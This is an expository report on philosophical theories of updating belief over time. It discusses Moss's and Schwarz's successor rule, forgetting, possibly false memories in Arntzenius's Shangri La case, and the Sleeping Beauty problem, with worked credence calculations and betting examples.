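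This is convincing for a belief state that continues from one moment to the next. It is less convincing when Ana thinks back to looking at her watch at 3:00, having updated her beliefs many times since. Her credences at 3:00 are not the ones she held immediately before her current ones, and she may no longer have those that came in between. To use what she recalls, she has to work out when it dates from, as she would with an entry in an old diary. Much ordinary remembering is like this, so the comparison with testimony fits it, even if it is a poor model of continuous updating.

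Moss could also keep the comparison but have the earlier self pass on more. Suppose that before the coma you write yourself a note that says, "When you read this, you will probably have been asleep for a week." The note includes your earlier self's opinion about the interval. When you wake, you know that this is your first waking since you wrote it, so you can recognise yourself as the person it is for, which someone hearing an expert usually can't do. You can then defer to the writer about the interval as well as everything else. The note gives the same answer as the successor rule, as long as you can tell that this is the waking it was about.

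### Accuracy and guaranteed losses

Schwarz also defends the successor rule with the kinds of argument that philosophers have long used to defend conditionalization. *Dynamic rationality* claims that under the usual idealized conditions, following the rule uniquely maximizes expected accuracy, and an agent is safe from Dutch books spread over time if and only if she follows it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, even though the agent finds each one acceptable when it is offered.

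Schwarz (2015) measures inaccuracy with the Brier score, which squares the difference between your credence in each proposition and its truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), then adds up the results. Your earlier self considers all the credences you might adopt after learning E that give E credence 1, and asks which she expects to have the lowest score. Since the truth of a self-locating proposition changes over time, she should ask how accurate they will be at the next update, when you will hold them.

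For a single proposition A, let x be the credence you might adopt. The earlier self wants to minimize

Cr_old(+A & +E) × (1 − x)² + Cr_old(+not-A & +E) × x².

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = Cr_old(+A & +E) / Cr_old(+E), which is exactly the credence that the successor rule prescribes.

In the coma case, the expected score for "the coma lasted a week" is 0.9 × (1 − x)² + 0.1 × x², where x is your credence on waking and lower scores are better. The expected score is 0.09 if you wake with credence 0.9, and about 0.74 if you wake with the pulling rule's credence of about 0.09. So before the coma you would much prefer your later self to ignore the feeling.

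Adding prices to the same case gives a simple Dutch book against pulling. Before the coma, a bookmaker offers you a ticket for $85 that pays $100 if the coma lasts a week. You are 90% confident that it will, so you value the ticket at $90 and buy it. When you wake, you value it at about $9, so you accept his offer to buy it back for $15. You have lost $70, however long the coma lasted. The bookmaker could do this knowing no more about the coma than you did, because you could both predict how you would change your mind.

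To prove that the successor rule avoids such losses, Schwarz turns every later bet into an earlier one. If you follow the rule and would accept a bet on A after learning E, you would already accept, at the earlier time, a bet on +A that is cancelled unless +E is true. The two bets pay the same in every case. So if a bookmaker could guarantee himself a profit with a mix of earlier and later bets, he could also do it with earlier bets alone. John Kemeny proved in 1955 that this is impossible with a finite number of bets if your credences obey the laws of probability. For the claim that systematic alternatives to the rule do allow a Dutch book, Schwarz refers to his 2012 paper.

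These proofs assume that updates happen at separate moments and that at each one you become certain of some E. The betting proof also assumes that you know beforehand that you will learn exactly one of a list of mutually exclusive findings, that you accept any bet you expect to profit from, and that you care only about money. Schwarz also begins with possibilities that have only one successor each, which leaves out people who split in two. He considers most of these assumptions harmless simplifications, and defenders of ordinary conditionalization usually make similar ones.

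More importantly, both arguments judge the new credences from the earlier self's point of view. If you were 90% confident, without good reason, that your coma would last a week, the rule still requires you to wake up 90% confident that it did, and this is the most accurate choice only when judged by your earlier credences. Conditionalization has the same limitation. Anyone who thinks that present evidence alone settles what to believe can ask why the earlier self's expectations should have any authority, and Schwarz says this is the main reason he and Meacham have persuaded so few people.

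Schwarz also gives an argument that doesn't involve bets or scores. Suppose you are certain that a proposition won't change its truth value, and you know which pieces of evidence you might get. It would be strange if rationality required your credence in it to go up whichever piece you got, since you could then have raised it already. This can't happen under the successor rule, because your earlier credence is a weighted average of the credences you might have next, and they can't all be above their average. Under the pulling rule, your credence in a day's coma was bound to rise from 0.1 to 0.91. Meacham defends a similar constraint, the Learning Principle, which requires your present credence in a de dicto proposition to lie within the range of credences that the updating rule might give you next.

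Meacham first states the successor rule only for what he calls "pure" cases, in which a person has a single predecessor and knows what her previous credences were. The coma patient's case is pure because she wakes up remembering that she was 90% confident of a week. If she had also forgotten that, the rule would still prescribe 0.9, but she would have no way of knowing it.

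## When memory may be lost or false

The coma patient woke up remembering that she had been 90% confident of a week, and Moss's first step relies on memories like this. But people forget and misremember. Ana may recall nothing she thought earlier, or recall a conclusion but not her reasons for it. She may also have a memory that could be false, or one she knows is false.

### Losing part of what one knew

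If Ana recalls nothing, the formula for the provisional credence has no Cr_old to start from, so the second step has nothing to conditionalize. Lingens, the amnesiac in the Stanford library, is close to this position. He needs some view of what is likely before he takes account of the shelves around him, and Moss's procedure can't give him one. Someone with a lifelong prior could conditionalize that prior on whatever evidence she had left.

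More often, people forget one thing and remember the rest. Spohn calls such changes "arational" and puts them in the same class as the effects of drink or brainwashing. We can train our memories or write things down, but he sees no point in rules about what to forget. Forgetting can also make people more certain. If Ana thought yesterday that her bus might leave at 10 or at 11, but has since forgotten that 10 was a possibility, she may now be sure that it leaves at 11.

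Spohn does think that reason has something to say about her other beliefs. Suppose forgetting has directly changed her credences in a list of exclusive possibilities F, such as the departure times. Her credence in any other proposition A should then be

New(A) = the sum, over all F, of Old(A | F) × New(F), provided that Old(F) > 0 for each F.

This is Jeffrey's rule again, except that the new credences in F come from forgetting rather than experience. Suppose Ana's credence that she has time for breakfast is 0.9 if the bus leaves at 11 and 0.3 if it leaves at 10.

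| | Bus at 11 | Bus at 10 | Time for breakfast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yesterday | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.84 |
| After forgetting which is more likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| After forgetting that 10 is possible | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

Spohn doubts that the usual betting arguments support this rule, because people should be wary of bets on conditions they may forget. The usual accuracy arguments don't seem to fit either, since people don't forget in order to get closer to the truth. He argues instead that the rule changes Ana's credences as little as possible. Among the credences that match her new ones about the bus, it picks those closest to her old ones, as judged by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

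The proviso excludes a common kind of forgetting. If Ana was certain yesterday that the bus leaves at 11, her credence that she will have time for breakfast, given that it leaves at 10, is undefined, so she can't use the rule now that she is unsure of the time. She could perhaps use her credence from before she looked up the time, if she remembers it.

Spohn also considers the case where she thinks she used to know more than she does now. She should then defer to her earlier opinion, as far as she can work out what it was. If she is 90% confident that yesterday she was certain the bus left at 11, and 10% confident that she was certain it left at 10, she should now be 90% confident that it left at 11. It would be incoherent for her to be evenly divided while nearly sure that she used to know it left at 11, unless she has since learned something that casts doubt on it. Averaging over her possible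 past opinions in this way can also help with vague memories, which would otherwise give Moss's first step only a range of answers.

### Conclusions without their grounds

Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, says he knows that the Chicago White Sox won baseball's World Series in 2005. He was in Australia, where it wasn't on television, and he doesn't remember learning the result. People know many things that they don't remember learning. This isn't an immediate problem for Moss, because her first step carries forward credences, not the reasons behind them.

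Forgotten evidence seems to be a problem for the view that people should believe only what their present evidence supports. *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz 2025) gives an example in which a renowned biologist tells you that frogs have three livers. Years later you still believe it but have forgotten how you came to. The belief still seems rational, though you appear to have lost your evidence. Schwarz doesn't rest his own case on this example, because he thinks Kevin McCain has a good reply to it. McCain's reply is that if you generally form beliefs about animal anatomy from good evidence, then holding this one is evidence that you once had good evidence for it.

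But even if the belief is still rational, once you have forgotten your grounds for it, you can't tell which later discoveries should change it. Suppose you started with credence 0.5, and the biologist was nine times as likely to tell you this if it was true as if it was false. Your credence rose to 0.9. Years later you meet him again, and he tells you the same thing. If you treat this as new evidence, the odds go from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, and your credence rises to about 0.99, although you have only had one person's word for it. And if he then admits that he was joking, you won't realise that your original belief came from him.

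### Shangri La

The best-known case of a memory that may be false comes from Frank Arntzenius, who also devised the case of the prisoner and the burning light. A fair coin toss decides your route to Shangri La. If it lands heads, you go through the mountains and keep your memories of the journey. If it lands tails, you go by sea, and a device at the gate replaces your memory of the voyage with the memory of the mountains that you would have had on the other route. You know all this before you set out.

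The coin lands heads and you travel through the mountains. While you can see them, you are certain of your route. Arntzenius argues that once you pass through the gate, your credence that you came through the mountains should drop to 1/2, because you would remember the mountains even if you had come by sea.

| Credence in the mountain route | Before the toss | On the way | In Shangri La |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
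| Mountain traveller | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sea traveller | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Conditionalization forbids this drop, since it can never lower a credence of 1. The passing of time doesn't explain it, because "I came through the mountains" doesn't go out of date. (Sleeping Beauty's case is more complicated, because her memory loss also leaves her unsure what day it is.) The successor rule also keeps the traveller's credence at 1, since she was already certain at the gate what she would remember inside. The mountain traveller therefore has to break these rules, as we might expect of someone whose memory has been tampered with, even though she has lost no memories and learned nothing surprising.

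Spohn gets 1/2 by going back to the credences you had before the toss. You were certain then that you would end up with a memory of the mountains, so having one now is no reason to favour either route. He admits that his analysis is incomplete. It compares your final state with the start and with the journey separately, and he has no general rule for updating when you gain knowledge and then lose it.

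He also shows that the fair coin isn't essential. If something without a known chance had decided the route, and your initial credence in the mountains had been x, you should return to x. But if you have forgotten x, he says, your final credence "may be anything".

### Less reliable devices

Suppose now that the device works only some of the time, and replaces a sea traveller's memory with probability q. If it fails, she remembers the sea. A mountain traveller is certain to remember the mountains, so for someone with that memory,

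P(mountains | memory of mountains) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × q) = 1 / (1 + q).

| q | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credence in the mountains | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

If your initial credence in the mountains was x, the formula becomes x / (x + (1 − x)q). You therefore need a more reliable memory to be confident of an unlikely event. With x = 0.1 and q = 0.1, remembering the mountains raises your credence in them only to about 0.53, even though the device usually fails. In the same way, Ana can discount a diary that someone may have altered, and an AI system can discount its stored records.

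The problem also arises in ordinary cases. Anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that she will misremember what she is looking at should be slightly less certain of it once she has looked away. Conditionalization rules out this loss of certainty, just as it rules out the drop to 1/2.

### Listening to a possible spy

Moss compares a doubtful memory to a remark from a speaker who may be lying, such as a spy. If a man tells you that the bridge ahead is safe, and you know he would say so whether or not it was, his remark should not change what you think about the bridge. If he only might be a spy, you should give his remark some weight, depending on how likely he would be to make it if it were false. The traveller can treat her apparent memory the same way.

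To apply this within Moss's procedure, we have to choose which of the traveller's earlier credences to start from. If she starts from those she seems to recall having on the path, Cr_old gives the mountains 1 and she can't lower it. She needs to start from before the toss, when she gave each route 1/2, and then conditionalize on "I seem to remember the mountains". She would have this apparent memory on either route, so her credence stays at 1/2. This is the right answer, but the method strains Moss's definition of newly learned evidence as what recall did not supply. The apparent memory has to be treated as evidence in the second step rather than as a credence to adopt in the first.

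The comparison also depends on independent evidence about the speaker. If you suspect that a man is a spy, your suspicion normally comes from something other than what he tells you. The traveller's suspicion comes from knowing about the coin and the device, and she knows about them only because she remembers being told. So she is using one memory to discount another. She is justified in doing this because, in the story, the device alters only memories of the voyage. If it could also have planted the memory of being told about the device, she would need other evidence, such as a ticket in her pocket or a witness. And if she had simply forgotten about the device, then according to Spohn she should conclude that she came through the mountains, whichever way she had come. The spy comparison therefore helps only someone who still trusts some of her memories.

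*person moments make sense of anthropics*, a reply to Arntzenius on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument. It treats a past self's credences as one more source of information. If forced memory loss has changed how those credences are connected to the present, one should update on that fact as usual, without departing from conditionalization. This is true if the traveller conditionalizes her credences from before the toss. But Arntzenius's point is about the credences she had just before she went through the gate, and conditionalizing those still gives her 1.

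### Genuine and apparent memories

The argument for 1/2 assumes that both travellers have the same evidence once they are in Shangri La. Weatherson rejects this assumption, using a variant of the case to argue that a person's evidence doesn't depend only on her present state. On his view, a fact that someone has retained can itself be evidence, so she doesn't always have to infer the past from how things now seem to her. This suggests that the mountain traveller may keep her certainty, because she has a genuine memory of the mountains and the sea traveller has only an apparent one. The same distinction would also separate a person from a duplicate with copies of her memories.

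Suppose that only genuine memories count as evidence. The sea traveller has no genuine memory of her route, so her evidence supports a credence of 1/2 in the mountain route, while the mountain traveller's supports a credence of 1. A traveller can therefore predict before the toss that her credence in the mountain route will either rise or stay the same. This is already suspicious, just as it was suspicious that the pulling rule made the coma patient's opinion move in a predictable direction.

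Schwarz's Three Chests case makes the difficulty worse. Exactly one of three chests contains treasure, and you give each a credence of 1/3. On Monday you look inside the red chest. If the treasure is there, at midnight someone puts you into the state you would have been in if you had found the chest empty. On Tuesday the same happens with the green chest. You know all this in advance. On Wednesday you seem to remember two empty chests, wherever the treasure is.

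| Treasure | Genuine memories on Wednesday | Credence in blue if only these count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue chest | Red empty, green empty | Nearly 1 |
| Red chest | Green empty | 1/2 |
| Green chest | Red empty | 1/2 |

Your credence in blue therefore goes up from 1/3 whatever happens. A bookmaker could exploit this without knowing where the treasure is. On Sunday you would pay $66 for a ticket that pays $100 if the treasure is not in the blue chest. By Wednesday you would value the ticket at $50 or less, so you would sell it back for $51 and lose $15. Schwarz adds that you could use the experiment to deceive yourself. If you were worried about a lump in your neck, you could arrange for the treasure to be in the blue chest if and only if the lump was benign. By Wednesday you would be more confident that it was benign, though you had learned nothing about your health.

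A defender of genuine memory might reply that a memory counts only if it could not easily have been false. Then even someone who had really seen two empty chests might have no usable memory of them. Schwarz anticipates this reply and suggests adding an unknown law of nature under which the treasure could only be in the blue chest. Then your memories of empty chests could not easily have been false, though you still have no way of knowing that.

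### Why Schwarz stays at a third

Schwarz's ideal is that people keep what they have learned. If you saw the treasure in the red chest, you should still be confident on Wednesday that it is there. But your Wednesday state can't depend on what you saw, because the midnight intervention makes it the same in every case. You could meet the ideal only by luck, for example if you were built to become confident on Monday night that the treasure was in the red chest, whatever you had seen, and it happened to be there.

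Schwarz prefers to read updating rules as design instructions, which cover what you would do in other circumstances as well as what you actually do. On this reading, in Three Chests you can follow neither the rule of keeping everything you have learned nor the genuine-memory view, because both require your credence on Wednesday to depend on what you saw. Schwarz considers a design that keeps earlier beliefs unless someone overwrites them, which would make you sure of blue in all three cases. He advises allowing for the interference and giving each chest credence 1/3 whatever you see, as if you weren't learning anything.

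The Brier score, where lower is better, supports him. If you are certain of blue, your score is 0 when you are right and 2 when you are wrong, so on Sunday your expected score is about 1.33. If you give each chest 1/3, your score is about 0.67 wherever the treasure is. But on his view, someone who has really seen two empty chests must give up a correct and well-founded belief, as the mountain traveller must in Shangri La.

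The result also depends on when you do this calculation. In a blog post called *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz imagines you on the mountain path just outside the gate. You can choose how your credence will change as you go in, and you want it to be as accurate as possible. You are certain that you came through the mountains, so the inaccuracy score you expect from a later credence x is (1 − x)², which is lowest when x is 1. But if you choose before the toss, and the device will leave you in the same state on either route, you expect 1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × x², which is lowest when x is 1/2. The case for dropping to 1/2 therefore depends on judging the plan as a design for both routes, rather than from the gate, where you would want to stay certain.

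### Memories known to be false

How you should respond to interference also depends on what it changes. In one variant of Three Chests, you see the treasure in the red chest, and overnight someone gives you a vivid memory of finding that chest empty but leaves your beliefs alone. Schwarz says you should dismiss the memory as false and keep believing the treasure is there, because you knew you would have this memory whatever you saw.

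In another variant, someone implants a strong belief that the red chest is empty. You might still be able to work out the truth if you were disposed to become undecided about the red chest after seeing treasure in it. When you woke up undecided, you could infer that you had seen the treasure. Schwarz rules out such inferences in the main case by making your Tuesday state completely independent of what you saw on Monday.

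Learning that a memory was planted can also be evidence about what happened. If a guard in Shangri La proves that the device altered your memory, you can be certain that you came by sea, because the device alters only sea travellers' memories. If it instead planted the same mountain memory in everyone, the guard's proof would leave your credence that you came by sea at 1/2. A planted memory may even be true, so what you can conclude depends on the circumstances in which someone would have planted it.

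You should also give up whatever you inferred from a memory that turns out to be false. If you have forgotten which of your beliefs came from it, you may keep some of them by mistake, as with the joking biologist.

### Whether forgetting is irrational

Schwarz quotes the philosopher Timothy Williamson's claim that "forgetting is not irrational". If Williamson is right, rules such as conditionalization seem to ask too much, because someone who forgets breaks them without being irrational. Schwarz replies with a case in which you watch someone put two apples into an empty box and then take one out. You should think that one apple is left, and if you think there are five, or have no idea, something has gone wrong. To get the right answer, you have to keep the information that two apples went in.

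Schwarz concludes that ideally rational people never forget. He compares forgetting to having to work out a mathematical problem, which an ideal reasoner would never need to do because she would already know the answer. But he thinks forgetting can be rational for people with limited minds, who may do better to store only what they expect to need. Similarly, Spohn thinks that if we could delete memories the way we delete files from a hard disc, we should delete illegitimate information first, then irrelevant information, then unimportant information. But he doesn't think human forgetting works this way.

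So part of the disagreement is about whether the rules are for ideal reasoners or for people. Someone who forgets about the two apples falls short of Schwarz's ideal, but Schwarz needn't blame her for it. Spohn would not call the loss rational or irrational, though he would assess how she adjusts her other beliefs afterwards. On either view, it can make sense to guard against forgetting. Spohn points out that people do this every day, and that societies maintain expensive historical institutions for the same purpose. A traveller to Shangri La could write down her route before she reached the gate and learn from the note afterwards which way she had come, as long as the device didn't alter notes as well.

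## Sleeping Beauty: whether waking up is new evidence

Sleeping Beauty's memory loss, unlike the Shangri La traveller's, leaves her unsure what day it is. On Sunday, researchers tell her that they will put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her on Monday and let her sleep through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they will wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday in the same state as before. When she wakes on Monday, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

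Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, begins with two quick answers to what Beauty's credence in heads should be when she wakes. The first is 1/2, because she had that credence on Sunday and knew all along that she would wake, so she has learned nothing that should change it. The second is 1/3, because if the researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, there would be about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so about a third of the wakings would follow heads. These frequencies don't settle which answer is right, because the coin would still land heads in about half of the runs, and it isn't obvious whether Beauty should count runs or wakings.

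Elga defends 1/3 with an argument that doesn't rely on repeating the experiment:

1. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin landed tails. Monday and Tuesday would seem exactly the same to her, and they belong to the same possible world, so she should give them equal credence. Tails-and-Monday is therefore as likely for her as tails-and-Tuesday.
2. The researchers don't need the result until Monday night, so they could toss the coin after the first waking without affecting her credence. If she then learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads would be her credence that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads. That should be 1/2, so heads-and-Monday is as likely for her as tails-and-Monday.
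3. The three possibilities are equally likely and add up to 1, so each gets 1/3.

David Lewis replied in 2001 that only new relevant evidence can change a credence, and that Beauty gets none by waking up. He concluded that she should keep 1/2 for heads and divide the other 1/2 between the two tails days. He accepted Elga's first step but rejected the second. Philosophers call those who answer 1/3 "thirders" and those who answer 1/2 "halfers".

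Elga agrees with Lewis that Beauty receives no new information, if that means evidence that excludes a possible world. He thinks her credence should change anyway, because the day has become relevant to how the coin lands, which it wasn't on Sunday. When she wakes, her credence in heads is 1/2 supposing it is Monday and 0 supposing it is Tuesday. Since she gives Monday a credence of 2/3, her overall credence in heads is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The drug doesn't explain the change, because it hasn't erased any of her memories by Monday morning.

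One problem with this view is that Beauty can predict on Sunday, when her credence in heads is 1/2, that it will be 1/3 on Monday. This violates Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which requires people who expect to stay rational to adopt now any credence they know they will have later. Elga takes the case to be a counterexample to the principle.

### What the two steps give

Moss's procedure can produce either answer. Beauty's Sunday credences in heads and tails are 1/2 each, and the first step divides each between the days it might now be. The result depends on how likely she thinks it is that today is Tuesday if the coin landed heads.

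If she already takes into account in the first step that she is awake, that credence is 0, because she sleeps through Tuesday after heads. Otherwise, she can leave open the possibility that it is Tuesday and she is asleep. Suppose she then divides her credence in each outcome evenly between the two days, and in the second step learns that she is awake.

| | Heads, Monday | Heads, Tuesday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
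| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Being awake built into step one | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Step one allows for a sleeping Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The same, after she learns that she is awake | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Applying Moss's two steps in this way is this report's own calculation, but the second route is familiar. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, uses the same four possibilities to work out how strongly Beauty's evidence supports heads.

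Earlier cases suggested that the first step should include only information that bears on elapsed time and on nothing else in doubt. The coma patient's waking passed this test, because she was certain to wake exactly once after either coma. Beauty is also certain to wake, but she wakes on only one day after heads and on both days after tails. Thirders will say that being awake today is therefore evidence for tails and belongs in the second step, while halfers will say that it isn't evidence about the coin and can go in the first. The test can't settle their disagreement, because they disagree about whether being awake today passes it.

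The patient's error in the coma case came from her misleading sense of time, so the case also does not show that waking never belongs in the second step. If she had divided each coma evenly between the two intervals, conditionalizing on having just woken would have left her at 0.9. With the same even division, Beauty goes from 1/2 to 1/3, so in her case the change comes from the number of wakings.

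Schwarz lists Moss's 2012 paper among those that derive 1/3 from rules for updating over time. He adds that some of these rules are incomplete, because they allow more than one answer and their defenders use intuition to exclude the unwanted one.

Terence Horgan defends the second route, on which waking is evidence against heads. Pust (2008), in *Horgan on sleeping beauty*, objects that this neglects important facts about epistemic probability, which is probability given someone's evidence. According to Schwarz, the difficulty is that Beauty isn't awake on Tuesday if the coin lands heads, and Pust takes her to be unconscious then. One may doubt that a person can assign any probability to being unconscious now, even as a step in a calculation. Schwarz sides with Horgan and remarks that Beauty could be dreaming.

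### Being told that it is Monday

Suppose that a little later on Monday the researchers tell Beauty what day it is. If she conditionalizes on this, she drops tails-and-Tuesday and rescales the rest:

| | On waking | After learning that it is Monday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lewis | 1/2 | (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3 |
| Elga | 1/3 | (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2 |

Lewis accepts that Beauty's credence in heads should be 2/3, which is hard to believe if the researchers haven't tossed the coin yet. She would know that the coin is fair and will be tossed that night, but still be twice as confident of heads as of tails.

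Some halfers, called double halfers, try to avoid this by keeping her credence at 1/2 both before and after she learns the day. Her credences on waking are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so she can't reach 1/2 by dropping one possibility and rescaling. Nick Bostrom defends such a position in *Sleeping beauty and self-location* and argues that it only appears to violate conditionalization. Schwarz thinks double halfers probably have to deny that ordinary probabilistic reasoning applies to self-locating propositions, and that the proposed alternatives have highly counterintuitive consequences.

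### One Sunday state with two successors

If the coin lands tails, Beauty will form the same beliefs on waking on Tuesday as she did on Monday, because the researchers return her to the same state. Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*, therefore treats tails as a case of fission, in which her Sunday state has two epistemic successors (next points at which she updates), one on each day. After heads it has only one.

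Most philosophers instead describe Beauty as having lost track of time. Schwarz objects, much as in the coma case, that earlier expectations can make up for a poor sense of time. If you knew when you fell asleep that a loud noise would wake you at 2 a.m., you can be confident that it is 2 even if 3 feels just as likely. Beauty knows on Sunday that she will next wake on Monday. She can't safely rely on that knowledge when she wakes, because she may already have relied on it yesterday.

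Schwarz also argues that the popular description favours halfers, although most people who use it are thirders. He changes the example so that a fair coin is tossed twice. If at least one toss lands heads, the noise wakes you at 2 a.m., and if both land tails, it wakes you at 3. Before you fell asleep, you had credence 3/4 in waking at 2. Your sense of time gives you no evidence for either hour, so you should still have credence 3/4 that it is 2. Beauty should then have credence 3/4 that it is Monday, which is the halfer's answer (1/2 + 1/4), not the thirder's 2/3.

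This argument seems weak. In the analogy, each result of the two tosses leads to only one waking, at 2 or at 3, but in Beauty's case tails leads to wakings on both Monday and Tuesday. The analogy replaces her two wakings with a lottery between them, and a thirder thinks it matters that she has both. Schwarz doesn't rely on the argument much. He says that it is only an argument by analogy and that fission is the better model.

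### How to compensate for losing information

Schwarz develops the fission model in his 2025 paper. He treats Beauty as an ideal reasoner, except that she may lose information and can't prevent it. He asks which way of updating would make her beliefs as accurate as possible, given that limitation.

On Sunday, Beauty is certain that her next waking will be on Monday. Under the successor rule, which is Schwarz's rule for people with reliable memories, she therefore wakes up certain that it is Monday, with credence 1/2 in heads. Schwarz calls this "steadfast halfing". Being told that it is Monday then doesn't change her credences. But if the coin lands tails, she will also be certain on Tuesday that it is Monday.

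Schwarz first supposes that Beauty knows in advance that the coin landed tails. If she is certain at both wakings that it is Monday, she is right on Monday and badly wrong on Tuesday. If she is evenly divided between the two days, she is moderately inaccurate both times. On the Brier score, where lower is better, certainty scores 0 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, while an even split scores 0.5 on each day (these scores are this report's addition). Schwarz thinks both days should count equally, so Beauty should be evenly divided.

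Schwarz argues that the risk of memory loss should affect what Beauty believes, even if she turns out not to lose any memories. In the original problem, nobody interferes with her memory if the coin lands heads, so one might say that in that case she should follow the ideal rule and be certain that it is Monday. Schwarz replies that if what is rational could depend on the unknown result of the toss, she should also be certain of heads whenever the coin lands heads. She could do this by always being certain of heads, but she would be right only by luck.

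Her credence in heads depends on how much the two tails wakings count against the single heads waking. The best credences are proportional to these weights:

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Best credence in heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total accuracy | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Schwarz prefers average accuracy to total accuracy, and argues for it with a case in which nobody loses any memories. Fred lives on a planet called Sunday with two moons, Monday and Tuesday. Tonight a machine will scan and destroy his body and rebuild it on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, the machine will also build a second copy on Tuesday. If total accuracy is what matters, Fred should wake up with credence 2/3 in tails. Schwarz thinks this is wrong, because it would imply that someone undecided about a version of quantum mechanics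 on which people constantly split should become ever more confident of it without any relevant evidence. Fred would also violate Reflection, although nothing threatens his rationality.

Schwarz gives another reason to reject the total. If accuracy scores are positive, splitting into many people with very inaccurate beliefs could be better than remaining one person with accurate ones. If the scores are negative, remaining one person with very inaccurate beliefs could be better than splitting into many with accurate ones. Neither result seems right, and it is odd for the answer to depend on the sign of the scores.

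With the average, Beauty wakes with credence 1/2 in heads and moves to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, as Lewis said. But Fred's case may be less relevant to hers than it looks. Schwarz notes that after heads, Fred doesn't exist on Tuesday, whereas Beauty is asleep. He thinks Fred's evidence on waking arguably supports heads to degree 1/2, while Beauty's supports it only to degree 1/3. So someone who agrees about Fred can still be a thirder about Beauty. Schwarz keeps 1/2 for Beauty because he denies that her present evidence alone determines what she should believe.

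### Bets against Beauty

Thirders have argued that a bookmaker can exploit a halfer. Schwarz is willing to accept this, since Beauty can't follow the ideal rule throughout the experiment, but he argues that a bookmaker can exploit thirders too:

| | Heads | Tails | Value to a thirder when offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunday's bet | +$8 | −$7 | +$0.50 |
| Monday's bet | −$9 | +$6 | +$1 |
| Both bets | −$1 | −$1 | |

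If the bookmaker makes the second offer only on Monday, Beauty can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in heads then rises to 1/2, so she refuses. Schwarz therefore has the bookmaker make the offer at every waking. After tails, the bet takes effect only if she accepts both times, and then it pays once. Let p be her credence that she accepts at the other waking, if the coin landed tails. Accepting is worth −9 × 1/3 + 6 × 2/3 × p = −3 + 4p dollars to her, so she accepts if p is above 3/4. But if she expects to refuse at the other waking, refusing now also makes sense, and some decision theorists allow either choice.

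In *Bayesian Beauty*, Milano disagrees about who is vulnerable to such bets. She argues that a standard Bayesian framework can represent the problem and that, when it is represented correctly, thirders satisfy the usual principles of rationality and are safe. Since the two sides differ over which bets count and how Beauty should choose between them, the bets do little to settle what Beauty should believe.

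### A Beauty who dreams

If Beauty is dreaming on the days when the researchers leave her asleep, she can have a credence in heads before she learns whether they will wake her. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, uses this to argue against Lewis. In this version, the researchers erase her memory on Monday night however the coin lands. Early on both Monday and Tuesday, she has a lucid dream, which is one in which she knows that she is dreaming. The argument has three steps:

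1. In the dream, her credence in heads is still 1/2. She dreams on both days whichever way the coin lands, so dreaming tells her nothing about it.
2. She doesn't know whether it is Monday or Tuesday, so she gives some credence to heads-and-Tuesday. Her credence in heads-and-Monday, x, is therefore less than 1/2.
3. The researchers wake her, which rules out heads-and-Tuesday. Her credence in heads becomes x / (x + 1/2), which is less than 1/2 whenever x is.

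For example, if x is 0.4, her credence in heads falls to about 0.44. Ackermans gets exactly 1/3 by adding that, in the dream, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely and the day independent of the coin. Each of the four possibilities then gets 1/4, as in the second row of the table for Moss's procedure. In that procedure, the 1/4 for heads-and-Tuesday was only a step in a calculation, but a dreaming Beauty actually has that credence and loses it when she wakes.

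Lewis would find the first premise hard to reject, because he says that waking up gives Beauty no relevant evidence, and all she learns after the dream is that she has been woken. A halfer could reject the second premise by saying that the dreamer should be certain that it is Monday. But that leads to steadfast halfing, the view that learning the day makes no difference, so it doesn't help anyone who thinks she should move to 2/3.

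A halfer could also refuse to conditionalize in the third step. Darren Bradley has suggested that conditionalization applies only if the things a person might learn form a complete list of exclusive alternatives. Beauty can learn that the researchers have woken her, but on Tuesday after heads she stays asleep, so she never learns that they haven't. Ackermans replies with another case. You know that it is June but have no idea of the date, and someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads and it isn't 1 June, you will die in five seconds. You survive.

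Surviving is plainly evidence for tails, even though you could never have learned that you had died. You started with credence 1/2 that the coin landed tails and 1/60 that it landed heads and it is 1 June, so conditionalizing on your survival raises your credence in tails to 30/31, or about 0.97. Under a rule that preserved Lewis's answer, you would move all your credence in heads to 1 June, and so have credence 1/2 that the coin landed heads and it is 1 June.

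This leaves the objection that Beauty doesn't dream in the original problem, or that norms of rationality don't apply to dreamers. Ackermans replies that people often apply these norms to things that are never awake, such as AI systems and teams of scientists. More importantly, remembering a dream that she would have had either way is no evidence about the coin. If people with the same relevant evidence may have the same credences, a dreamless Beauty may also have a credence below 1/2. A halfer who rejects this has to say that how Beauty came to have her present evidence also matters. Schwarz accepts something like this view, but it goes beyond Lewis's claim that she has learned nothing relevant.

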